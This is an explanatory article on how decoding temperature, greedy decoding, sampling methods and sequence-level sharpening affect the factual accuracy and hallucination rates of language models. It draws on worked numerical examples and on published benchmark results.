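# What decoding temperature does and does not do to factual accuracy in language models

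## How a language model chooses words and what counts as a factual error

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is trained on large amounts of text to calculate how probable each possible next word is. A procedure called decoding then uses these probabilities to choose each word. Temperature, the best-known decoding setting, is a number that controls how strongly this choice favours the most probable words. At a low temperature, decoding nearly always selects the most probable word, and less probable words appear more often as the temperature rises.

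Many guides recommend a low temperature for questions of fact. Judging that advice requires knowing something about how decoding works and being clear about what "factual" means, since people use the word in several ways.

### From a question to a word

When a user asks a language model "What is the capital of Australia?", software first splits the question into tokens, each a word or part of a word. From these tokens the model calculates a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens of thousands. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The decoding procedure picks one token and appends it to the text, and the calculation runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the procedure picks a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

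Temperature enters at the softmax step. If z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where exp is the exponential function and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the formula in this form, and so does Mistral's *Temperature*, a guide that the French AI company wrote for developers. At T = 1 the model's original probabilities stay as they are.

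Suppose that only three tokens have any real chance of coming next, with logits of 3, 2 and 1. (The numbers are invented.) The formula then gives these probabilities:

| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 3 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| Sydney | 2 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| Melbourne | 1 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is exp((z_i − z_j) / T), so it depends only on the temperature and the gap between their logits. A gap of 1 makes "Canberra" 2.7 times as probable as "Sydney" at T = 1, 7.4 times at T = 0.5 and 1.6 times at T = 2. As T approaches 0, the ratio grows without limit and the top token's probability approaches 1. As T becomes very large, the probability of each of the three tokens approaches one third.

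Dividing every logit by the same positive number never changes their order, and the formula has no term for truth. If "Sydney" had the logit of 3, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise the probability of that wrong answer from 66.5% to 86.7%.

Most answers are longer than one token, and temperature applies separately at each token. The probability that a model gives to a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from all the text before it. "Most probable" can therefore refer to a token, an answer or a complete text, and it is necessary to specify which. In an example from Mistral's guide, the company asked its Mistral 7B model to name the best mythical creature in a single word. The most probable first token was "Dragon", the second was "Un", probably the start of "Unicorn", and the third was "Drag", which also leads to "Dragon". The probability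 of the answer "dragon" is the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell it, so an answer with many such sequences can be the most probable one even if none of them begins with the top token.

### Ways of choosing a token

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. The formula approaches greedy decoding as T falls to 0, but at 0 it would require dividing by zero, so software usually treats a setting of 0 as greedy decoding. Sampling draws a token at random according to its probability. At T = 1 in the table, about two draws in three produce "Canberra".

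Sampling from the entire vocabulary has a drawback. Each improbable token has hardly any chance by itself, but there are tens of thousands of them, and together they come up often enough to spoil a text. Holtzman and colleagues call them the "unreliable tail". A low temperature shrinks the tail, and two other methods cut it off:

- Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1, and draws from those.
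- Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales and draws in the same way.

With p = 0.9 and T = 1, "Canberra" and "Sydney" together reach 91%, so "Melbourne" drops out and the share of "Canberra" rises to 73%. Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p sampling because no single k suits every position in a text. A fixed k lets in bad candidates after phrases where one token holds nearly all the probability, and it excludes good ones after phrases where hundreds of words would do equally well. The top-p set instead shrinks and grows with the distribution.

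Beam search instead looks for a whole text with high probability. At each step, it extends several partial texts and keeps the most probable ones. This can find a text that greedy decoding misses. Suppose the first token is A with probability 60% or B with probability 40%, and the best continuation has a probability of 50% after A and 90% after B. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with a text of probability 30%. A beam search that keeps two partial texts finds the one that starts with B, which has a probability of 36%. Beam search is still an approximation, because there are far too many possible texts to check them all.

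### The advice to turn the temperature down

A common belief is that a low temperature, or always taking the most probable token, makes a model's answers more factual when a question has a correct answer. Much of this advice comes from the companies that build the models. Cohere's documentation page *Temperature* recommends values below 1 for tasks with a "correct" answer, such as question answering and summarization. Anthropic, in the notes to its Ruby library, advised programmers to stay closer to 0.0 for analytical and multiple-choice tasks and closer to 1.0 for creative ones. An OpenAI help article calls a temperature of 0 "best" for most factual uses, such as data extraction and truthful question answering. Noble (2024), in *What is LLM Temperature?*, written for IBM, suggests low values for tasks that require "precision and factual accuracy". A teaching page from the University of New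 Mexico says this framing is everywhere, from technical documentation to practitioners' tips. Several leading models no longer let users set temperature. For example, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the parameter for GPT-6 Astra.

The belief combines three claims: a low temperature makes answers repeatable, makes them correct more often, and makes the model invent less. Any one of these could be true while the others are false.

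Repeatability follows most directly from the formula, because a lower temperature sharpens the distribution and leaves less to chance. The companies disagree about a temperature of 0. Cohere says it "will always yield the same output", while Anthropic warned that even 0.0 does not make results fully deterministic.

Deterministic output can still be wrong, as it is from a program that returns "Sydney" every time. Yet advice on temperature often claims determinism and accuracy together. Mistral describes responses at lower temperatures as "more deterministic and accurate" and recommends very low values for mathematics, classification and healthcare. Lowering the temperature can help because some errors are unlucky draws. In the table, where the right city ranks first, moving from T = 1 to T = 0.5 cuts the share of wrong answers from about 33% to 13%, but that gain depends entirely on the ranking.

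Aspose, a software vendor, states in its product documentation that a high temperature raises the rate of hallucination (false or unsupported statements by a model) on factual questions. In *Gemini 2.0 flash thinking temperature*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reports that people who run models on their own machines commonly believe the temperature should stay below 0.7 to avoid hallucinations. Neither page includes a measurement, so they are evidence only that people hold this belief.

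Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Toward Epistemic Stability*. These engineers at Trane Technologies, a heating and cooling manufacturer, accept that a lower temperature reduces variation between runs. They hold that it cannot prevent hallucinations caused by missing, outdated or wrong associations inside the model, so they did not use it as a remedy. They argued this from how temperature works and did not test it. OpenAI's help article partly reflects both positions. It cautions that randomness is not the same as "truthfulness", then in the next sentence recommends a temperature of 0 for truthful answers.

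### Four things that "factual" can mean

Factual accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, or the share of statements that are true. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose training data ended in September 2023. Asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, the model answers Tokyo, in 2021. This counts against accuracy because it is false: the Paris Games had already taken place.

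Faithfulness is agreement with the documents that the user supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary in which the regulator rejected it. That summary is both unfaithful and untrue, but an answer can also be unfaithful and true. Bang and colleagues imagine a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. If the user asks where the Games took place according to the document, "Paris" is true of the world but unfaithful to the text.

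Fabrication is a specific false or unsupported answer where the model should have declined. In an example from Bang and colleagues, a user asks a model about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, and the model describes the store's unique collections of novels.

Abstention is declining to answer, for instance with "I don't know". It is the right response in the bookstore case, and Bang and colleagues built one of their tests entirely from questions about things that do not exist. They also point out that abstaining prevents invented content but adds no knowledge.

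Researchers do not agree on which of these failures the word "hallucination" covers. Bang and colleagues do not count the Tokyo answer as a hallucination, because it is out of date but matches the training data. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the word for any plausible but false statement, which would include the Tokyo answer. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) stresses that the choice of definition affects measurement, because a benchmark (a standard test for models) can detect only the failures its definition includes. Two studies of temperature and "hallucination" may therefore have counted different things.

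A model's accuracy and its number of fabrications can both rise at once, though the two measures are easy to confuse. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the other 60. If it instead guesses on those 60 and gets 3 right, its accuracy rises from 40% to 43% and its fabrications rise from 0 to 57. OpenAI makes the same point with birthdays. A guess has a 1-in-365 chance of being right and an abstention has none, so a test that scores only accuracy rewards guessing.

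OpenAI's own models show the effect. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the company reported these results:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but it also gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Anyone who compared the models on accuracy alone would miss this and choose o4-mini.

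A newer benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, scores the two properties separately. It defines accuracy as the share of all questions answered correctly. Its "hallucination rate" is wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. The SimpleQA figures give a hallucination rate of 99% for o4-mini and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini under that definition.

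Different models lead on accuracy and hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, while two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Models can also improve on one measure alone. When Artificial Analysis (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, the hallucination rate had dropped from 92% to 51% without a loss of accuracy. So an experiment that finds more right answers at a lower temperature has tested the claim about correctness, but testing the claim about invention requires a separate count of wrong answers and abstentions.

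## How temperature changes the chance of a correct answer

Temperature never changes the order in which a model ranks candidate tokens, so lowering it far enough makes a correct answer more likely if it ranks first and less likely if it does not. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that can never change the top choice. For a question with a one-token answer, greedy decoding is therefore right exactly when the correct token ranks first.

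### Two questions worked through

Dividing the logits by T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and then rescaling the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, the power is 2. Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.46, so the top token's new probability is 0.36 / 0.46, or about 0.78.

The first two rows of this table use those three probabilities and differ only in which token is correct. The last two rows mix the two kinds of question. T = 0 means greedy decoding.

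| Chance of a correct answer | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth ranks first (0.6) | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Truth ranks second (0.3) | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Truth first on 70% of questions, second on 30% | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Truth first on 40% of questions, second on 60% | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

On the 70/30 test, greedy decoding beats sampling at T = 1 by 19 points. On the 40/60 test, it loses by 2 points because it misses every question where the correct answer ranks second, while sampling gets some of them right. The two methods are equally accurate when the correct answer ranks first on three sevenths of the questions, or about 43%.

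The best setting in the last row is T = 0.5, which beats both greedy decoding and sampling at T = 1. A formula for how fast each probability changes explains why. If β stands for 1/T, then

dp_i / dβ = p_i (z_i − z̄)

where z̄ is the average of all the logits, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. Cooling raises the probability of every token whose logit is above this average. The average itself climbs as the temperature falls, until only the top token is left above it. A correct token in second place can therefore gain at first and lose later.

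Suppose a wrong token has a probability of 0.40, the right one has 0.35, and 25 others have 0.01 each. The chance of a correct answer is 35% at T = 1, 43% at T = 0.5, 37% at T = 0.25, 21% at T = 0.1 and zero under greedy decoding. Lowering the temperature first shifts probability from the unlikely tokens to the top two, and then from the right token to the wrong one. So a moderately low temperature can improve accuracy on a question that greedy decoding always gets wrong.

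### Why greedy decoding wins when a model is calibrated

In a real test, nobody knows in advance for which questions the model will rank the correct answer first. Calibration makes a general result possible. In a perfectly calibrated model, a token's probability matches how often such tokens are correct, so tokens with a probability of 0.6 are correct 60% of the time.

If a calibrated model gives three answer tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on each of many questions, greedy decoding is right on 60% of them. Sampling at T = 1 draws the top token 60% of the time, and that token is right 60% of the time, so it contributes 0.6² to the accuracy. Adding the other two tokens gives a total accuracy of 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46.

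In general, greedy decoding is right with probability max p_i, and sampling at T = 1 is right with probability Σ p_i². This sum is a weighted average of the p_i, with each p_i as its own weight. An average cannot exceed its largest value, so greedy decoding is always at least as likely to be right as sampling. The two are equally likely to be right only when all tokens with nonzero probability have the same probability.

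The same argument applies at every other temperature. Changing T changes only the weights in the average, and lowering it shifts weight toward the larger values. In the example, the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.40 at T = 2 to 0.46 at T = 1, 0.53 at T = 0.5 and 0.60 at T = 0. For a calibrated model, the usual advice to use a low temperature is correct on average, though greedy decoding in the example still fails on the 40% of questions where the model does not rank the correct answer first.

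Psychologists call the sampling strategy probability matching, and people often use it. If someone knows that 60% of cases are positive and guesses "positive" at random 60% of the time and "negative" otherwise, they are right in 52% of cases, compared with 60% if they guess "positive" every time.

Greedy decoding does at least as well as sampling at T = 1 even under a weaker kind of calibration, in which only the top token's probability, p, has to match how often it is right. Sampling draws the correct token with probability p when that is the top token, and with probability at most p otherwise, because no other token is more probable than the top one. The chance of a correct sample is therefore at most p × p + (1 − p) × p, which equals p, the accuracy of greedy decoding.

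Without calibration, the guarantee no longer holds. In the 40/60 test above, the model gives its top token 60% and is right only 40% of the time. But overconfidence alone does not make sampling more accurate. If a model splits its probability 0.9 to 0.1 between two answers and the first is right 60% of the time, greedy decoding scores 0.60 and sampling 0.58. Sampling scores higher only if the first answer is wrong more often than right. If it is right 40% of the time, greedy decoding scores 0.40 and sampling 0.42.

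Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured how well real models meet this weaker condition for whole answers. They drew 50 responses to each question at T = 1 and grouped those with the same meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence and compared it with how often that group was right.

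In more than 650 experiments on trivia, hard factual questions and mathematics, base models, which are trained only to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. This was true even of models with under a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Models with post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, were often overconfident, because much of that training rewards preferred answers rather than accurate probabilities. Most people use post-trained models, so the guarantee is weakest for the products the advice is about.

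### A birthday the model does not know

Calibration concerns right and wrong answers, but whether a model invents an answer depends on how "I don't know" ranks against the invented answers. Suppose someone asks for the birthday of an obscure person, and nothing in the model's training indicates the date. Suppose also that each date, and "I don't know", is a single token.

In one version of the case, the model assigns "I don't know" a probability of 4% and spreads the other 96% evenly over 365 dates, at about 0.26% each. In another, "I don't know" still has 4%, but one date has 5%, perhaps because it is common in the training text, and the other 364 have 0.25% each.

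| Chance of "I don't know" | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dates equally probable | 4% | 39% | 100% |
| One date at 5% | 4% | 25% | 0% |

At T = 1, the two models behave almost identically, and both name a date 96% of the time. Under greedy decoding, one always abstains and the other always gives the same invented birthday, because the probability of one date differs by a few percentage points between the models. A temperature of 0 therefore prevents fabrication only if "I don't know" is already the most likely answer. If it is the second most likely, the final reduction in temperature to 0 removes the abstentions that sampling would have produced.

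### A test on questions about images

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering*, turned the argument from calibration into a condition that researchers can check, and tested it on models that answer questions about pictures. These models produce answers token by token, as text-only models do, so the mechanism is the same. Most of the answers were short, either a multiple-choice letter or a number read off a chart.

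Their theorem compares confidence with calibration error, the average gap between a model's probability for an answer and the true chance that the answer is right. Greedy decoding is the better choice if

(confidence in the top answer − confidence in sampled answers) ≥ (calibration error of the top answer + calibration error of sampled answers)

with every term averaged over the questions. The proof rests on the fact that accuracy can differ from confidence by no more than the calibration error. To take invented numbers, a confidence of 0.85 with an error of 0.05 means that greedy decoding is right at least 80% of the time. If the sampled answers have an average confidence of 0.72 and an error of 0.06, sampling is right at most 78% of the time. A second, alternative condition covers models whose lower-ranked answers are badly calibrated. Both conditions are sufficient and not necessary, so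 a model that fails them may still do best with greedy decoding.

Chen and colleagues used 200 training questions from ChartQA, a test about charts, to estimate whether the condition held for top-k sampling with k from 2 to 5. It held for all four values, which correctly predicted that greedy decoding would do better than sampling on 1,920 separate questions.

The main experiment used three models, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion parameters and the older LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion. Chen and colleagues ran them on ChartQA, on MMMU (university-level questions with images) and on BLINK (visual common sense). They compared greedy decoding with six sampling methods at temperatures of 0.7, 1 and 2, averaged the sampled results over four runs, and reported the best settings they found for each sampling method. The percentages of correct answers with temperature alone include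 these:

| Model and test | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.7 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, ChartQA | 48.3 | 76.1 | 79.6 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, MMMU | 33.7 | 41.1 | 43.0 | 45.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, ChartQA | 8.8 | 19.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, MMMU | 31.4 | 32.9 | 32.4 | 34.8 |

Three models, three tests and three temperatures give 27 comparisons between greedy decoding and the best sampling method. Greedy decoding won 24 of them by more than the standard deviation between runs. The other three all involved LLaVA-1.5. Greedy decoding tied one, led another by no more than the standard deviation, and lost the third, on MMMU at T = 1, where it scored 34.8% and top-p sampling scored 35.7%. LLaVA-1.5's top answers were also the worst calibrated of the three models, which fits the theory, but a single loss by less than a percentage point is weak evidence.

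Most of the loss in accuracy from sampling came at high temperatures. At T = 0.3, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored between 43.6% and 45.4% on MMMU, depending on the method and the run, and it scored 45.4% with greedy decoding (T = 0). Moving from 0.3 to 0 would probably change accuracy little on questions like these.

The same model was nearly calibrated on ChartQA. Its top answer to each question had an average confidence of 87.6% and was right 86.2% of the time, while its second answer had an average confidence of 7.8% and was right 7.4% of the time. Sampling the second answer instead of the first was therefore nearly always a mistake, and usually a serious one. Across 177 questions that greedy decoding got right and top-k sampling got wrong, only 2.5% of the sampled answers meant the same as the correct one. Some were far off, such as 26,000 instead of 2.6.

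Removing the images made the effect smaller. On 1,531 text-only questions from MMLU, an exam-style test covering many subjects, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 73.2% with greedy decoding, 72.9% at T = 0.7, 71.2% at T = 1 and 71.9% at T = 2. On a separate 96-question test of hallucination about images, 34% of answers contained hallucinations with greedy decoding and 36% with plain temperature sampling, a difference of only about two answers.

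These models are small by current standards, and the results would differ for a model that ranks the true answer first more or less often. Greedy decoding's advantage also became less clear when a model wrote out its reasoning before answering. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL-Thinking, greedy decoding scored 45.7% on BLINK, and three of the six sampling methods did better, reaching up to 47.1%. Chen and colleagues then let the model sample its reasoning and used greedy decoding only for the final answer. This improved scores in 20 of the 21 combinations of method and test they tried, by up to 2.9 points.

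### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole texts

The proofs above are about choosing among answers. In the theorem of Chen and colleagues, "greedy" means taking the most probable answer. Greedy decoding does that for a one-token answer, but with a longer answer it can miss the most probable text, as in the earlier beam search example.

Suppose a text can begin with token A, with probability 0.6, or token B, with probability 0.4. A has three possible continuations, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the full texts that start with A have probabilities of 0.24, 0.18 and 0.18. B has only one continuation, so its full text has a probability of 0.40. Greedy decoding starts with A and returns the text with probability 0.24, although the text that starts with B is more probable.

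Lowering the temperature leads toward the same result. At T = 0.5, the first token is A with probability 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. Squaring the probabilities of the whole texts, and rescaling them so that they add up to 1, gives a very different distribution:

| Text | Original probability | Each token at T = 0.5 | Whole texts squared | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first continuation | 24% | 33% | 20% | 100% |
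| A, second continuation | 18% | 18% | 11% | 0% |
| A, third continuation | 18% | 18% | 11% | 0% |
| B | 40% | 31% | 57% | 0% |

Cooling token by token made the most probable text less likely, cutting it from 40% to 31%. Squaring whole texts raised it to 57%.

Token-level sharpening and whole-text sharpening add and square probabilities in different orders. The probability of A is the sum of the probabilities of all texts that start with A. Token-level sharpening at a temperature of 0.5 squares that sum, which gives 0.6² = 0.36. Whole-text sharpening squares the probability of each text and then adds the results, which gives 0.24² + 0.18² + 0.18² ≈ 0.12. For B, both methods give 0.16 because only one text starts with B. Token-level sharpening thus favours a first token with many continuations, even if each of them is improbable.

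In the unknown birthday example, greedy decoding can invent a date even though "I don't know" is by far the most probable answer, at 4% against 0.26% for each date. A model that writes dates as "January 9" produces the month first, and the probability of "January" is the total for its 31 dates, about 8%. If abstentions begin with "I", that token has a probability of only 4%, so greedy decoding picks a month and then completes the date.

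Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, called the usual method of applying temperature token by token "myopic". They instead trained models to apply it to the text as a whole, and raised accuracy on a multiple-choice analogy test by 10%. Mattei and Loureiro found that the token-by-token method can make a model's output less predictable as the temperature falls. In their example, two first tokens are almost equally probable. The next token is close to a coin toss after the slightly more probable one, and nearly certain after the other. Lowering T from 0.5 to 0.1 favours the more probable first token, and the entropy (unpredictability) of the two-token text rises from 1.52 to 1.55 bits. The effect is slight, and whether it occurs in full-sized language models is an open question.

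Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) proved in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that greedy decoding always finds the most probable text if that text has a probability above one half. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, none of which exceeds 1, so it can be above one half only if every token's probability is too. Each token then ranks first at its step, so greedy decoding picks it. At one half or below, greedy decoding can fail, as it did in the example with 0.40. Short, high-confidence answers often meet the condition, but a page of reasoning almost never does. When the condition isn't met, finding the most probable text is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method does it efficiently for every model.

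A more probable text is not necessarily more accurate. Chen and colleagues also tried beam search on ChartQA, where it scored between 81.0% and 81.4%, while greedy decoding scored 83.1%.

### Drawing from the sharpened distribution of texts

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, aim to sample texts as in the "whole texts squared" column, but with the fourth power instead of the square. They call this target the power distribution. It can strongly favour a token with a single likely continuation. If one token has a probability of 0.60 split equally among ten continuations, and another has a probability of 0.11 with only one continuation, the fourth power makes the second token the likelier start. Karan and Du argue that this suits reasoning, where an attractive early step may have only weak continuations.

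Nobody can calculate the power distribution directly, because the rescaling step would require adding up every possible text. Comparing two texts is easy, however, since the unknown total cancels out of their ratio. Karan and Du used this in a procedure called the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm:

1. The model extends the text by a block of 192 tokens, sampled at T = 0.25.
2. The procedure picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there on.
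3. The procedure keeps the new version or returns to the old one, at random. The odds depend on the ratio of the two texts' probabilities, raised to the fourth power, with a correction for how readily the model produces each version.
4. After ten such attempts, the model adds the next block.

The method needs no training and no answer key, but by Karan and Du's estimate it generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary decoding. They tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on 198 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA, written by experts. For comparison they also trained the models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions to mathematics problems. The percentages of correct answers were:

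| Model | Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

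The comparison in Karan and Du's results that is most relevant to temperature is between power sampling and low-temperature sampling, though they stress how close power sampling comes to reinforcement learning. Power sampling scored higher than low-temperature sampling in all six rows of their table, so sharpening whole texts helped beyond lowering the temperature. On MATH500, however, an ordinary low temperature supplied more than half of the improvement for every model, with far less computation. On GPQA, which depends more on knowledge, the gain for Qwen2.5-7B was 1.5 points, or three questions.

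Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) later cast doubt on the explanation in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*. They found that these procedures do not reach the power distribution in any realistic amount of computing time. They also examined *Power-SMC* (2026), a faster method that extends many partial texts in parallel, copying the strong ones and dropping the weak ones. In a run with 64 partial texts, the final set descended from only six distinct beginnings. They conclude that such methods work by searching for probable texts.

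A much simpler search did nearly as well as *Power-SMC* on MATH500. Talwar and colleagues generated 16 texts at a low temperature, and every 64 tokens they kept the four most probable texts and copied them. Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.0% with this search, compared with 70.6% with *Power-SMC* and 63.1% with low temperature alone. On GPQA, the same model scored 31.9% with *Power-SMC* and 31.4% at a low temperature, while Phi-3.5-mini scored higher at a low temperature (29.4%) than with *Power-SMC* (28.0%).

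They also trained models to match the power distribution much more closely. On GPQA, the post-trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 41.0% after this training, up from 35.1% at a low temperature, while Phi-3.5-mini stayed at 29%. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B produced texts that were far too short, a common problem with highly probable texts. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), from researchers at Intel, reports more success with a different training method, which raised accuracy on MATH500 by up to 23 points over the untrained model at the same temperature, with a single generation per question.

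The original procedure did not clearly improve accuracy on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied it to Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME, a demanding mathematics competition. It scored 13.8% on the 30 problems from 2025, compared with 13.3% for greedy decoding, and 10.0% on 90 older problems, compared with 11.1% for greedy decoding. It also raised the share of responses that never reached a final answer from 12% under ordinary sampling to 22%.

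Even exact sampling from the power distribution sharpens the probabilities of whole texts rather than answers. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) points out that the probabilities of different lines of reasoning to the same answer are therefore not added together before sharpening. In the example with A and B, this means that squaring the probabilities of whole texts can raise or lower the chance of a correct answer. If the three texts that start with A give three different wrong answers and B is right, squaring raises the chance from 40% to 57%. If all three reach the right answer by different routes and B is wrong, squaring lowers the chance from 60% to 43%, whereas a per-token temperature of 0.5 would raise it to 69%. To sharpen answers directly, a method must first add up the probabilities of all the texts that reach each answer. Voting over several samples does this approximately.

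## Short-answer and exam questions at different temperatures

On most short-answer tests, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 changes accuracy by a few percentage points at most. As the temperature rises above 1, accuracy holds steady up to a point that differs between models, then collapses. Several experiments that varied only the temperature support both findings. They provide much less evidence about invented answers, because few of them counted wrong answers and abstentions separately.

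### Multiple-choice exams between 0 and 1

Renze and Guven (2024) ran an early systematic test in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*. They built a 100-question multiple-choice exam from ten existing question sets, taking ten questions from each, on subjects such as science, medicine, law and mathematics. Nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2, reasoned step by step and answered every question ten times at each of 11 temperatures from 0.0 to 1.0.

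Renze and Guven found that accuracy did not change significantly with temperature for any of the nine models they tested, although most scored slightly lower as the temperature rose. The same was true of GPT-3.5 with five different prompts and on a longer exam of 1,000 questions, where chance alone would produce differences at least as large 40% of the time (p = 0.40). They still recommended a temperature of 0, because it makes results easier to reproduce and does not lower accuracy.

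A change in accuracy can be real without being statistically significant. Suppose a model always gets the same 60% of questions right and misses the rest. Its scores on two separate sets of 100 questions could easily differ by 10 points because of which questions were drawn, and only a gap of about 14 points would be statistically significant. Asking the same questions at both temperatures removes this variation, but only if the statistical test compares each question's results at the two temperatures.

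Renze and Guven used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which treats the scores at each temperature as if they came from separate sets of questions. Its statistic, H, averages about 10 for 11 unrelated groups when temperature has no effect. H was below 4 for seven of the nine models, so the scores varied far less between temperatures than they would between unrelated groups. The test was therefore too insensitive to rule out a small loss, such as the two-point loss on MMLU that Chen and colleagues found between greedy decoding and T = 1.

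GPT-3.5 showed significant differences across temperatures on two of the ten subjects, the analytical reasoning section of the US law school admission test and the mathematics section of the SAT. Average accuracy on both stayed similar, but the results for individual questions changed. At T = 0, the model tended to get a question right on all ten attempts or on none. At higher temperatures its results were more mixed, and it missed some questions it had got right at T = 0 while correctly answering some it had missed.

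The multiple-choice format also hides fabrication. With four options, a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right, and a correct guess earns the same score as a correct answer the model knew. One of Renze and Guven's prompts required the model to pick an option, which ruled out abstention. They acknowledged that the format may have limited the effect of temperature and recommended further tests with open-ended answers.

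Newer models show equally small changes on open questions. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared T = 0 and T = 1 on 1,094 questions about long-tail knowledge, the kind that rarely appears in training text. The four models included OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemma 4 31B, and GPT-5.6 Sol graded the answers. The share of questions with complete recall changed by at most 0.46 percentage points, or five questions. For every model, the 95% confidence interval for the change included zero.

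This is better evidence of a negligible effect than the 100-question exam, because it uses more than ten times as many questions and a test that compares each question's results across the two temperatures. Although its scores were stable, Qwen3.6-35B fell short of complete recall on 84% of the questions at both temperatures.

Two other tests gave similar results. In *MedVH*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4V's accuracy on questions about medical images changed only slightly when they varied the temperature. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), a much larger test with supplied documents, T = 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 54 of 90 combinations of model, text length and hardware.

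### Why accuracy collapses above 1

Renze and Guven also ran GPT-3.5 at higher temperatures. Its accuracy dropped quickly above 1.0, and at about 1.6 its text was incoherent and its score was zero.

The softmax formula shows why such a collapse can be abrupt. Suppose one sensible token competes with 100,000 nonsensical ones, each with a logit 15 lower. At T = 1, the nonsensical tokens together hold only 3% of the probability. Raising the temperature narrows the gap for all of them at once, and their number does the rest. A wider gap of 20 delays the collapse:

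| Chance of a nonsensical token | T = 1 | T = 1.3 | T = 1.6 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap of 15 | 3% | 49% | 89% | 98% |
| Logit gap of 20 | 0.02% | 2% | 27% | 82% |

These chances apply at every token, so long answers start to fail at lower temperatures than short ones. With a gap of 20, a 50-token answer avoids nonsense 99% of the time at T = 1 but only 36% at T = 1.3. A one-token answer still avoids it 98% of the time at T = 1.3.

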